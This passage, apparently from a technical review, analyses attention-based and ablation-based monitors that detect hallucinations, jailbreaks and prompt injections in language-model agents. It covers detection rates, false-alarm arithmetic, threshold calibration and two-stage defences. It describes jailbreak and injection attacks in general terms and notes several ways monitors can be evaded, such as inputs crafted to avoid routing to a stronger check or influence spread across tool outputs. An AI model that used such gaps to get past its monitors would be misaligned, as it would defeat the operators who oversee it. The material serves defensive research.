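| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 0.583 | 0.619 | 0.634 | 0.648 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.616 | 0.630 | 0.656 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.611 | 0.630 | 0.605 | 0.663 |
| **Mean** | **0.598** | **0.645** | **0.656** | **0.694** |

*AUROC for hallucinations on models unseen in training, from Bar-Shalom and colleagues.*

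About half of LEMON's lead over raw probabilities comes from training a network on the sequence of probabilities, which raised the mean from 0.598 to 0.645. Adding attention raised it by another 0.049. Attention alone did about as well as probabilities alone, and the two together did better than either, so each must contain information the other lacks.

The benefit of attention also varied widely, from 0.102 and 0.084 on the two Llama-2 models to only 0.014 to 0.033 on the other four. The five training models included a relative of every test model from the same developer, so the benefit might be even smaller for a new family. Tests on ten further models included new families, but they compared LEMON only with raw probabilities.

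Adding attention can make a monitor worse if its network depends on the order of heads. A version of LEMON that used both attention and token probabilities, but with an ordinary, order-sensitive network, scored 0.587, less than the network trained on probabilities alone. An operator who wants a monitor for a new model should therefore first test a detector trained on token probabilities, which don't require access to attention weights.

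### Predicting whether a jailbreak will work

For jailbreaks, LEMON predicts from the prompt alone whether the attack will succeed, before the model starts to answer. Because there are no answer tokens yet, it has no token probabilities to use and relies entirely on attention. Bar-Shalom and colleagues added the same 119-character string to 3,000 harmful requests. The string came from an automated search for text that makes models comply. An automatic grader judged whether each answer really helped with the request. The attack succeeded on about 8% of requests to the Llama-2 models and 52% of requests to Mistral-Nemo.

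On unseen models, the version of LEMON that mixes information between heads had a mean AUROC of 0.650, and the version that had done best on hallucinations had 0.633. A much simpler score that needs no training reached 0.585. This score is the average attention, over all heads and layers, from the last prompt token to the instruction tokens, which can include the system message. Like Attention Tracker, it treats low attention to the instructions as a warning sign.

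On the two Qwen models, the simple score averaged 0.677, while the two versions of LEMON averaged 0.616 and 0.670. Only the Qwen models had a real system message, which was 24 tokens long. The other four models had just a marker of two to four tokens in its place, which gave them little to attend to. Deployed assistants often have long system messages, so simple attention to the instructions may be more competitive there than its overall average suggests.

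The experiment also tests only part of jailbreak detection. Every prompt was an attack, so the results don't show how well LEMON can distinguish attacks from harmless requests. The added string was always the same, so within any one model, only the request could affect the outcome. LEMON may therefore have learned which kinds of request models tend to answer, which a classifier that reads only the text could also learn. The large differences in success rates between models don't rule this out, because the same requests could be the most likely to succeed in every model. Attacks that use role-play or spread a request over several messages would need separate tests.

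### Machine-made labels and small models

People had labelled hallucinations for only three of the six main models (the two Llama-2 models and Mistral-7B), so Bar-Shalom and colleagues used Qwen2.5-32B as a judge to label the other three. They checked 90 of its annotated answers and found that it rarely missed a hallucination but often flagged statements that the source supported. For example, it marked "located in Santa Barbara, CA" as unsupported, although the business record gave Santa Barbara as the city.

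Errors like this can make a detector look worse than it is. Suppose its true AUROC is 0.75, a fifth of the windows the judge flagged are actually correct, and the detector scores those windows like any other correct text. The measured AUROC would then be $0.8\times0.75+0.2\times0.5=0.70$. This may partly explain why LEMON averaged 0.730 on the models with human labels and 0.658 on the others. But the same judge also labelled much of the training data, so LEMON could have learned to reproduce the judge's mistakes, which would inflate its results.

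The 16 models in the LEMON study were released from 2023 to 2025 and had 135 million to 13 billion parameters. Vazhentsev and colleagues tested RAUQ on a 70-billion-parameter model, but RAUQ has no trained weights to transfer. It is therefore unknown whether a monitor trained on small models would work on the much larger ones that many operators now use.

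## Thresholds, false alarms and running cost

An AUROC is the average detection rate over all false-positive rates from 0 to 100%. A monitor in use has one threshold and so one false-positive rate, which usually has to be very low because nearly all its inputs are harmless. An operator therefore needs to know the detection rate at that false-positive rate.

### From AUROC to detection rate

Suppose the scores of harmless and bad cases both follow normal distributions with the same spread, and their averages are $d$ standard deviations apart. The difference between a random bad score and a random harmless one then has an average of $d$ and a standard deviation of $\sqrt2$, so the AUROC is $\Phi(d/\sqrt2)$, where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below $z$. Solving for $d$ gives the detection rate $D$ at any false-positive rate $F$:

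$$D=\Phi\left(\sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(\mathrm{AUROC})+\Phi^{-1}(F)\right)$$

A threshold that flags only 1% of harmless cases must be 2.33 standard deviations above the average harmless score. With an AUROC of 0.949, the average bad score is 2.31 standard deviations above the average harmless score. The threshold is therefore almost equal to the average bad score, so the monitor misses about half of the bad cases.

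| AUROC | Monitor and test | $F$ = 10% | $F$ = 1% | $F$ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.949 | Attention Tracker, successful attacks on Qwen (Gupta and Tembey) | 85% | 49% | 22% |
| 0.694 | LEMON, hallucinations in unseen models (Bar-Shalom and colleagues) | 29% | 5% | 0.9% |
| 0.57 | Attention Tracker, AgentDojo (Kawasaki and Lee) | 15% | 2% | 0.2% |

*Estimated share of bad cases caught, assuming normal scores with equal spread.*

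These are estimates, since real scores may not be normally distributed. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (Liu, 2026) measured detection rates at a 1% false-positive rate for fifteen prompt-injection detectors that read only text. One of them, Sheltron, can also take the user's request as input. Adding the request raised its AUROC on AgentDojo from 0.86 to 0.91 but cut its detection rate from 20.1% to 9.0%. The formula gives 21% without the request, close to the measured rate, but 33% with it.

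The formula fails when a few harmless cases get very high scores. Suppose a detector scores 98% of harmless emails below every attack and the other 2% above every attack. Its AUROC is 0.98, so the formula predicts a 72% detection rate at a 1% false-positive rate. But any threshold that flags only 1% of harmless emails is higher than every attack's score, so the detector catches no attacks.

Measuring the false-positive rate directly takes a lot of harmless data. Gupta and Tembey set no threshold, and with their 1,000 harmless prompts, a threshold for a 1% false-positive rate would depend on the ten highest scores. Kawasaki and Lee's 51 AgentDojo cases are too few to measure a rate that low.

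### How many alarms are real

Suppose an agent takes a million steps, and 100 of them involve a successful attack. At a 1% false-positive rate, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.949 raises about 49 true alarms and 10,000 false ones, so only one alarm in about 200 is real. If a person needs five minutes to check each alarm, checking the false ones takes more than 800 hours. The monitors with AUROCs of 0.694 and 0.57 would raise as many false alarms but only five and two true ones, respectively.

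In general, if a share $\pi$ of steps are bad, the share of alarms that are real is

$$\frac{\pi D}{\pi D+(1-\pi)F}$$

A higher threshold increases the share of alarms that are real but misses more attacks. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the best of the three monitors would raise about 22 true alarms and 1,000 false ones. If the threshold were high enough for half of its alarms to be real, it would catch only about one attack in 200, although the assumption of a normal distribution is least reliable at such extremes.

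The share of alarms that are real also depends heavily on how common attacks are. Kale and Vishwanath (2026), in *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection*, assumed that 1% of tool outputs contain an attack. They note that this is higher than estimates for web pages but close to the rate for résumés. At 1%, about a third of the best monitor's alarms would be real.

Default thresholds can produce false-alarm rates much higher than 1%. Kale and Vishwanath tested activation probes trained in the standard way on AgentDojo, and the default threshold flagged a median of 315,000 out of every million tool outputs. Checking those at one second each would take about 88 hours. The email assistant test of Attention Tracker described earlier used a false-positive rate of 10%, which would mean 100,000 false alarms in a million harmless steps.

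A low false-positive rate per step can still disrupt many tasks, because an agent usually reads several tool outputs to complete one. At a rate of 1% per step, a 20-step task would have an 18% chance of at least one false alarm if the steps were independent. PIGuard, a small text classifier, flagged 29.5% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo at its default threshold, including a confirmation that a password had been updated. Liu counted a task as blocked if a detector flagged any of its harmless outputs, and by that measure PIGuard would have blocked 59.8% of tasks.

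### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues (2026), in *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, use a method called risk control to choose a threshold that limits false alarms. Their monitor scores every step of an output, with low scores meaning danger, and raises an alarm the first time the score falls below the threshold $\lambda$. They count false alarms per output, so the limit applies to the whole output, however many steps it has.

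The operator collects $n$ safe outputs and counts how many of them, $k(\lambda)$, the monitor would flag at each possible threshold. To keep the false-positive rate at or below $\varepsilon$, the operator picks the highest threshold for which

$$\frac{k(\lambda)+1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon$$

With 999 safe outputs and a false-alarm limit of 1%, the monitor may flag at most nine of them. With fewer than 99 safe outputs, no threshold meets the condition. The added 1 in the numerator allows for the next output, whose score the operator hasn't seen yet.

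This guarantee holds on average over the sets of outputs the operator might have collected, so an unlucky set can still give a rate above 1%. Schirmer and colleagues also describe a stricter version, which keeps the rate within the limit for, say, 95% of such sets. It would allow only three flagged outputs out of 999, and it needs at least 299 safe outputs even if the monitor flags none.

Neither version guarantees that the monitor detects anything. A monitor that assigned random scores could meet the 1% limit while catching only about 1% of attacks. Schirmer and colleagues showed how much the choice of score matters by monitoring a small model's solutions to maths problems. With a limit of about 30% on false alarms, a separate verifier model caught more than 90% of wrong solutions. The model's own token probabilities, which need almost no extra computation, caught about half. They did not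 test attention scores, but the same calibration would work for them.

An operator can instead limit the share of failures that the monitor misses. A limit of 1% requires at least 99 labelled failures. If 100 steps in a million involve a successful attack, collecting that many from normal use would mean labelling about a million steps. The limit would also cause many more false alarms. By the formula above, a monitor with an AUROC of 0.949 would have to flag about half of all harmless cases to catch 99% of attacks.

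### When the data change

The guarantee assumes that new outputs come from the same distribution as the calibration outputs. Even then, it covers only the overall false-alarm rate. Suppose 99% of an assistant's tasks involve short emails and 1% involve bank statements, and the monitor falsely flags 0.5% of the emails and half of the statements. The overall rate is just under 1%, so the monitor meets the limit. If statements later make up 20% of the tasks, the rate rises to about 10%.

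Attention monitors may be especially sensitive to longer documents or a retrained model, because either can shift the scores without any attack. After either change, the operator has to recalibrate the threshold.

Kale and Vishwanath measured how well detectors work when moved to new applications. A simple text classifier caught 38% of the successful attacks in the new applications with a threshold that flagged 1% of normal tool outputs in the old ones, and 87% with a threshold that flagged 1% of normal outputs in the new ones. The same change reduced the share caught by their best activation probe from 82% to 74%. Resetting the threshold therefore doesn't always catch more attacks, but it does keep the number of false alarms predictable.

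Resetting the threshold this way requires normal traffic but no examples of attacks. A few unnoticed attacks in that traffic do little harm, because 100 attacks among a million steps, for example, can hardly affect a threshold that flags 10,000 of those steps.

### The cost of reading attention weights

Attention monitors are cheap compared with ablations, but how cheap depends on how the software gets the weights.

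| Operation | Test | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Storing all attention weights (Kawasaki and Lee) | 2,048-token prompt | Peak memory rises from 1.7 to 9.6 GB |
| Storing hidden states for a probe (Kawasaki and Lee) | 2,048-token prompt | Peak memory rises from 1.7 to 2.2 GB |
| Collecting statistics for five detectors (*FlashAttention with Statistics*) | Qwen3-8B | 16% more time at 2,000 tokens, 1.4% at 35,000 |
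| Running LEMON (Bar-Shalom and colleagues) | Llama-2-13B | 6% to 8% more generation time |
| Recomputing weights for AT2 (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | Llama-3.1-8B | Less than half a forward pass |
| Ablations that match AT2 (Cohen-Wang and colleagues) | New output | At least 32 forward passes |

Memory is the main problem with storing the weights. Each head's attention matrix grows with the square of the prompt length, so the extra 7.9 GB at 2,048 tokens would become about 126 GB at 8,192. The effect on speed can be much smaller. *VisConf* (2026) compared standard attention code, which stores the weights, with FlashAttention on a 3-billion-parameter model. The standard code took 0.99 to 1.18 times as long, with the largest slowdown when the model generated 32 answers to each question.

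Most monitors don't need the full matrix. Attention Tracker uses only the weights from the last token of the prompt. For a model with 1,024 heads and a prompt of 2,048 tokens, that is about 2 million numbers, or 4 MB at two bytes each. Kawasaki and Lee's software stored the full matrix, and they suggest keeping only the last token's weights as a future improvement. The robot safety filter in *Your Model Already Knows* (2026) runs the model with its usual efficient code, saves the hidden states and then recomputes the attention weights of a single head.

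Some of the summaries that *FlashAttention with Statistics* collects add almost no overhead. The share of attention on the prompt, which Lookback Lens relies on, can accumulate as the code works through the text. The sink scores that SinkProbe uses add more overhead because they sum the attention that one token receives from many others. Those weights become final only after the code has processed each row, so it must calculate the raw scores a second time. On the test example with the most weights, collecting all the statistics took 53 milliseconds and 23 MiB of memory, compared with 501 milliseconds and 2.1 GiB for storing the weights.

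The faster version of LEMON adds 2.6 milliseconds to each generated token, and LEMON's own neural network accounts for only 0.3 of those. Most of the rest goes to extracting the attention weights, which forces the model to use slower attention code, and to updating the graph. Bar-Shalom and colleagues measured this on a single example, so the overhead could be quite different for longer prompts.

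Operators may also need to modify their software. In *OrigaMI*, Blum, Silberstein and David (2026) changed the attention code in vLLM, a program for running language models at scale, so that it also exports attention weights above a chosen threshold. *vLLM Hook v1* (2026) describes a plug-in that gives access to a model's internal states in vLLM and includes Attention Tracker as one of its examples.

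An activation probe needs much less memory than stored attention weights, so using attention is worthwhile only if it improves detection. *FlashAttention with Statistics* tested whether it does by adding attention features to hallucination detectors that already used hidden states and token probabilities. The F1 score improved significantly in 6 of 12 combinations of dataset and model, and never fell significantly.

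In these tests, a small open model read a finished answer and its source text. This setup also works for answers from a closed model. Because the attention weights come from the small model, they may help detect a hallucination but can't explain why the closed model produced it.

### False assurance

A monitor gives an operator false assurance when its detection rate for the failures that matter, at the threshold in use, is well below the rate the operator relies on. For example, a monitor that catches half of all attacks gives false assurance if the operator's safety plan assumes it catches 95%. Even a monitor that catches only 5% of hallucinations gives no false assurance if everyone who relies on it knows this.

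Treating a low score as proof that a step was safe can give people false assurance. In the earlier example, with 100 attacks in a million steps, each step has a 99.99% chance of being safe before the monitor runs. If the best monitor raises no alarm, that chance rises to 99.995%. An operator could truthfully report that more than 99.99% of unflagged steps were safe, but this would be almost entirely because attacks are rare, and the monitor would still have missed 51 of the 100 attacks.

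Too few alarms can be a warning sign. A monitor set to a 1% false-positive rate should raise about 10,000 alarms in a million steps. If it raises only 500, the scores have probably shifted since calibration, and the monitor may be missing more attacks too. A normal number of alarms is weaker evidence that the monitor works, because nearly all alarms are false whether or not it still detects attacks.

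Heatmaps can mislead people reviewing alarms. Attention Tracker's score for Llama-3 8B comes from three heads, so a heatmap of average attention over all 1,024 heads doesn't show what triggered the alarm. It might highlight the start token or, as in Cohen-Wang and colleagues' football example, a seemingly arbitrary one. A reviewer who assumes the highlighted text caused the alarm could then dismiss a real attack. A heatmap of only the three heads would show what the monitor responded to, but not whether the highlighted text changed the model's output.

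Detection can be much lower in use than in tests if the tests use the wrong kind of data. At a 1% false-positive rate, PIGuard caught 95.1% of injections in BIPIA, a benchmark of attacks in emails, tables and code, but only 2.1% in AgentDojo. Liu found that PIGuard's training data included 1,116 BIPIA inputs, though not the attacks used in the test. Attention Tracker's average AUROC was 0.97 on short prompts and 0.57 on AgentDojo, which correspond to estimated detection rates of 63% and 2% at the same false-positive rate.

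Data from the right application can still make a poor test if attacks and harmless cases differ in ways other than the attack itself. In the standard AgentDojo test for activation probes, the harmless cases come from other moments in the attacked conversations. Kale and Vishwanath distinguished the two with an AUROC of 0.91 to 0.98 using only the position in the conversation and the lengths of the texts. They then ran the standard probes on the same moments from the same tasks with no injection. At the default threshold, the probes flagged a median of 80% of these harmless cases in applications included in their training data. The standard test would have led an operator to expect far fewer false alarms.

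Even a signal that passes well-designed tests can lose its value once developers optimise models against it or attackers optimise their inputs to evade it.

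## Using attention to trigger or narrow a stronger check

A second model can often check thousands of false alarms, which is too many for people to check by hand. A monitor can therefore use an attention score to trigger this stronger check, or to select the part of a long text that the second model should read, instead of relying on the score alone.

A first stage of this kind can raise many more false alarms than a monitor that blocks users directly, because a false alarm that only leads to further analysis only uses extra computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, trained a probe to recognise conversations in which a model's answer could have serious consequences. At a 1% false-positive rate, the probe found 43% of these conversations and the best language-model monitor found 55%, too few for either to work alone.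 The probe found far more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic uses such a design against jailbreaks. A small classifier checks every exchange and sends about 10% of them to a classifier that uses roughly three times as much compute. The small classifier accounts for about 77% of the total compute because it checks everything. A later version with an activation probe as its first stage used an eighth as much compute. Attention weights could offer a similar saving if they miss few attacks.

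### AgentWatcher: attention picks what a second model reads

AgentWatcher checks an action that an agent is about to take, such as a payment. Wang and colleagues describe these steps:

1. An attribution model reads the user's task, the outside text and the proposed action in one forward pass. It can be a different model from the agent, so the method also works for agents built on closed models.
2. AgentWatcher computes the average attention from the action's tokens to every token of outside text.
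3. It finds the ten-token window with the highest average and keeps it, along with the 150 tokens before it and the 50 after it. It repeats this until it has three passages that don't overlap, or about 630 tokens.
4. A monitor model with 4 billion parameters reads these passages, a summary of the task, the action and a list of rules. It gives a short explanation and a verdict, and quotes any malicious instruction it finds.

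One rule counts any request for work beyond the user's task as an injection. Another rule exempts instructions from a source the user named, such as Alice's email when the task is to read it.

The passages are wide because some tokens of a malicious instruction may get little attention. Models often gather the content of a passage at a few tokens, such as full stops, and attend to those instead. In a decoder, a full stop can only gather information from the text before it, so it makes sense to keep more text before the window than after it.

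AgentWatcher always sends the three highest-ranked passages to the stronger check, so it needs no attention threshold. Attention only has to rank text correctly within one prompt, which is what most faithfulness tests measure.

On 200 AgentDojo cases with GPT-4o-mini as the agent, AgentWatcher reduced the share of successful attacks from 22% to 1% or less. When there was no attack, the agent completed 71% of tasks with AgentWatcher and 73% without it. But attention contributed little to this result, because the monitor model did just as well when it read all the outside text. Narrowing the text with attention made a larger difference on six datasets of longer texts, tested with two kinds of attack.

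| What the monitor model read | Direct attacks | Combined attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 39% | 58% |
| All the outside text | 5.8% | 0.3% |
| Segments chosen by log-probability | 4.2% | 2.7% |
| Segments chosen by average attention | 8.2% | 4.2% |
| Segments chosen by AT2 | 4.3% | 4.2% |
| AgentWatcher's passages | 3.0% | 0.3% |

*Share of attacks that succeeded, averaged over the six datasets in Wang and colleagues' comparison.*

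Narrowing the text to fixed segments chosen by average attention was worse than not narrowing it. On government reports, 18% of direct attacks succeeded with average attention, compared with 6% when the monitor read everything. AT2, which learns a weight for each head, did better than average attention on direct attacks but no better on combined ones.

AgentWatcher's passages did best, although they also come from average attention, so their gain over the average-attention segments probably comes from how AgentWatcher divides the text. Wang and colleagues explain that fixed segments can split a malicious instruction in two. Placing the windows with AT2 scores might work even better, but the comparison doesn't include that combination.

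Each AgentWatcher check takes about 8.2 seconds, mostly because the monitor model writes out its reasoning. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend running it only before high-risk actions, such as shell commands, and skipping routine ones like reading files. In this design, an action on the high-risk list triggers the check, and attention only narrows what the check examines.

The second model can also misjudge text that attention has correctly found. In one test, a user asked an agent to buy a pencil set, and the inbox held an email in which Alice asked for a light bulb and gave her account name and password. The monitor flagged the email as an attack. No one could tell from the text alone whether Alice's request was genuine, so better attribution would not have helped.

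Wang and colleagues also let attackers optimise their wording against the agent and the monitor model together. On a code-completion dataset, 6% to 8% of these attacks succeeded, compared with 55% to 60% without AgentWatcher.

### CausalArmor: ablation before risky actions

CausalArmor uses ablation instead of attention and saves computation by choosing when to run it. Kim, Parmar and colleagues (2026), in *CausalArmor*, apply it only when an agent proposes a privileged action, such as sending a message or changing a file. They compare the influence of the user's request with that of each tool output. For a part $X$ of the context $C$ and a proposed action $Y$ that is $|Y|$ tokens long, the score is

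$$\bar\Delta_X=\frac{\log P(Y\mid C)-\log P(Y\mid C\text{ without }X)}{|Y|}$$

By default, CausalArmor flags any tool output that scores higher than the user's request. Suppose an agent proposes a payment in a 20-token call with a log-probability of −10. Removing the user's request would lower the log-probability to −14, and removing an email returned by a tool would lower it to −40. Each score is the drop divided by the number of tokens, so the request scores $4/20=0.2$, the email scores $30/20=1.5$, and CausalArmor flags the email.

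Many closed models don't provide the probabilities this requires, so a smaller open model, Gemma-3-12B, computes them. It processes the full context and all the shortened versions in one batch. With eight tool outputs, the batch contains ten versions. Processing them together adds little waiting time but takes about ten times as much computation as a single pass through the small model.

After an alarm, CausalArmor has another language model rewrite the flagged output to remove instructions and keep the facts. It also hides the reasoning that the agent wrote after reading that output, because the agent may already have accepted the malicious instruction as part of its plan. The agent then chooses its action again. When the reasoning was left visible, the average attack success rate rose from 0.29% to 1.75%.

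| Agent model | Defence | Harmless tasks completed | Relative time on harmless tasks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | None | 53.6% | 1.00 | 32.5% |
| | PromptArmor | 41.2% | 2.44 | 0.6% |
| | CausalArmor | 56.3% | 1.30 | 0.6% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | None | 89.4% | 1.00 | 19.0% |
| | PromptArmor | 74.2% | 2.20 | 0.0% |
| | CausalArmor | 82.5% | 1.27 | 0.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | None | 92.8% | 1.00 | 8.9% |
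| | PromptArmor | 77.3% | 1.78 | 0.3% |
| | CausalArmor | 86.6% | 1.22 | 0.1% |

*Results on AgentDojo, from Kim and colleagues. The last column gives the most successful of three attacks.*

CausalArmor stopped about as many attacks as PromptArmor, which uses a language model to clean every tool output, and added much less delay. This is good evidence for checking selectively. However, CausalArmor lowered the share of harmless tasks completed by six to seven percentage points on the two stronger models. In a harder test, where the attacker could read the conversation and alter a shop's database, CausalArmor reduced the attack success rate on Gemini 3 Pro from 89% to 4%.

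Some harmless tasks will trigger the alarm even if ablation measures influence accurately. If a user asks an agent to follow the instructions in a file, the file should determine the action. CausalArmor may then flag the file, and the outcome depends on whether the rewriting model correctly identifies which instructions the user wanted followed.

Repeated text causes the opposite error. Two emails with the same malicious instruction could both score near zero, like the two mentions of the meeting date in the earlier example. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that attackers might spread influence over several tool outputs, and they suggest removing outputs in groups. They expect most attacks to depend on one decisive passage, as those in their tests did. Attention could help choose the groups, since it may rank both copies highly, but this would need testing.

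*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a check that reruns the agent's latest step with the outside text rewritten to weaken any instructions in it, and blocks a tool call if the agent no longer makes it. The check needs neither attention nor probabilities. In the paper's tests, no fixed attack succeeded, and 6.6% of attacks optimised against the defence succeeded on Gemini 2.5. The agent used about twice as many tokens in total, so an operator might want to use an attention score, which takes little compute, to decide which calls to check.

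### The arithmetic of two stages

Suppose the attention score catches 80% of attacks and the stronger check catches 95% of those passed on to it. Together they catch $0.80\times0.95=76\%$ of attacks. Even a perfect stronger check would raise this only to 80%, because the other 20% never reach it.

The product is exact if the 95% comes from attacks that the first stage passed on. If it comes from all attacks, the result also depends on whether the two stages miss the same ones. *Estimation of the sensitivity and specificity of two serum ELISAs*, a study of tests for a disease of sheep, gives the general formula:

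$$D_{\text{both}}=D_1D_2+\mathrm{Cov}$$

where $D_1$ and $D_2$ are the detection rates and the covariance is positive if both tests tend to catch the same cases. With rates of 80% and 95%, the total must lie between 75% and 80%.

Two stages can still do much better than one. At a 10% false-positive rate, an attention monitor with an AUROC of 0.949 catches an estimated 85% of attacks. If the second stage catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless cases it receives, the system catches 81% of attacks with an overall false-positive rate of 0.1%. The attention monitor alone would catch about 22% at that false-positive rate. In practice, the second stage may wrongly flag more than 1%, since the harmless cases it receives already looked suspicious.

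The first stage's threshold should therefore be low enough to catch nearly every attack. By the formula in the previous section, this monitor would have to send about 25% of harmless cases to the stronger check to catch 95% of attacks. A monitor with an AUROC of 0.57, the average Kawasaki and Lee measured for Attention Tracker on AgentDojo, would have to send 92%, so the stronger check would run almost as often as it would without a first stage.

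### Clearing cases or adding alarms

These calculations assume that attention acts as a filter, so a case with a low score passes without the stronger check. Attention can instead add alarms to those of another monitor without cancelling any. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* calls the first arrangement the AND rule, which requires both tests to be positive, and the second the OR rule, which requires only one.

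Take a defence that catches 80% of attacks, and the weak monitor with an AUROC of 0.57. At a 10% false-positive rate, the monitor catches an estimated 15% of attacks. If the two make independent errors, the results are:

- As a filter, the monitor lowers detection from 80% to $0.15\times0.80=12\%$.
- As an addition, it raises detection to $1-0.20\times0.85=83\%$.

A monitor added to another defence can use a weaker signal, because the other defence still runs on every case, including those the monitor misses. The operator only has to decide whether the extra detections justify the extra false alarms. In this example, catching three more attacks in every hundred means flagging up to 10% of harmless cases, which is a poor trade-off if people have to check each flagged case.

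Adding an attention monitor to another monitor works best when the two tend to miss different attacks, as Attention Tracker and PIShield did in Gupta and Tembey's tests. An operator could also use attention to extend AgentWatcher's list of risky actions, so that an unusual attention score triggers a check before an action that would normally be exempt. This catches more attacks, but saving computation requires using attention as a filter.

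Narrowing a text also filters it, because AgentWatcher's monitor reads only the three passages. Suppose the monitor catches 90% of malicious instructions in a full document and 97% in short passages. Narrowing then raises detection to 92% if the passages contain the instruction 95% of the time, but lowers it to 82% if they contain it only 85% of the time. An operator should therefore measure both how often the passages contain the instruction and how often the monitor catches it when they do.

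### Passing on uncertain cases

A monitor that uses little compute can also flag or clear the obvious cases and send only the uncertain ones to a stronger monitor. McKenzie and colleagues' system sent the cases nearest the middle of a probe's ranking to a language model and averaged the two scores. This did better than either monitor alone for the same amount of computation. However, half of the test cases were high-stakes, so the two classes met in the middle of the ranking. If only one step in 10,000 is an attack, the middle of the ranking is full of harmless steps, and an operator would have to send the cases near the alarm threshold instead.

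*D²-Monitor* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, May 2026) tested a more elaborate rule on diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps instead of writing one token after another. A small probe classifies the hidden states at every step as safe or unsafe. The monitor counts the steps where the probe's score is close to the boundary between the two, and passes the case to a larger probe if there are too many.

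The monitor's F1 score was 1.4 to 3.5 points higher than that of the best alternative when training and test data came from the same dataset, and 2.7 to 4.3 points higher when they didn't. When the researchers used the small probe's own scores to choose about half the cases for the larger probe, the larger probe was 12 to 14 percentage points more accurate on those cases than the small one. When they chose cases by the language model's uncertainty about its next tokens instead, the advantage was only about 7 points.

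D²-Monitor reads hidden states rather than attention, so it provides evidence only about routing. It suggests that a good routing signal should predict when the first stage will be wrong. Its routing can miss inputs that the first stage misclassifies but places far from its decision boundary. Liu and colleagues note that an attacker could craft such inputs to avoid the larger probe. With an attention monitor, a long bank statement that shifts every score could accidentally keep an input from reaching the stronger check.

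### Auditing the attention score by ablation

If the stronger check runs only on flagged cases, its results show how many alarms are false but not how many attacks the attention score missed. An operator can estimate the number missed by running ablations on a random sample of the unflagged cases. The sample must be random because cases picked for looking suspicious are unlikely to represent the rest.

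For a sampled action, the audit removes each tool output and the user's request in turn, as CausalArmor does, and records whether any tool output affected the action more than the request did. If one did in 50 of 1,000 cleared cases, the attention check misses dominant outside text in about 5% of the cases it clears, give or take 1.4 percentage points. Most of these cases will be harmless, such as when the user asked the agent to follow a file, so the 5% measures how often the check misjudges influence rather than how often it misses attacks.

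Attacks are usually too rare to measure with random audits. If an audit of 1,000 cleared steps finds no attacks, the true attack rate among cleared steps could still be as high as 0.3%, or 3,000 per million. To estimate how many attacks the attention check misses, the operator can plant known ones in copies of real tasks, with the tools disconnected so they can't do harm. If the check clears 30 of 200 planted attacks, it misses about 15% of that kind, give or take five percentage points. Real attackers may write different kinds, so this estimate may not apply to them.

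Auditing adds little compute because it covers few cases. With eight tool outputs, an audit takes ten passes, so auditing one step in 100 adds an average of a tenth of a pass per step. The operator can learn more from the same number of audits by sampling some cases more often and weighting the results to correct for it. Suppose an audit covers 20% of cleared cases near the threshold and 1% of the others, and finds ten errors near the threshold and two elsewhere. Each error near the threshold then represents five errors, and each of the others represents 100, so the estimated total is $10\times5+2\times100=250$ errors. Most of these are far from the threshold, so a rule that sends only uncertain cases to the stronger check would never find them.

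Audits have the same blind spots as the ablation they use, so some should remove groups of tool outputs together to catch instructions repeated across them. Kim and colleagues also advise periodically rechecking the small model that computes CausalArmor's scores, since changes in formatting can affect its errors. An attention score should likewise be rechecked after any change to the agent's model or tools. If the audited error rate rises, the operator can stop using attention to clear cases and run the stronger check on all of them until the score has a new threshold.
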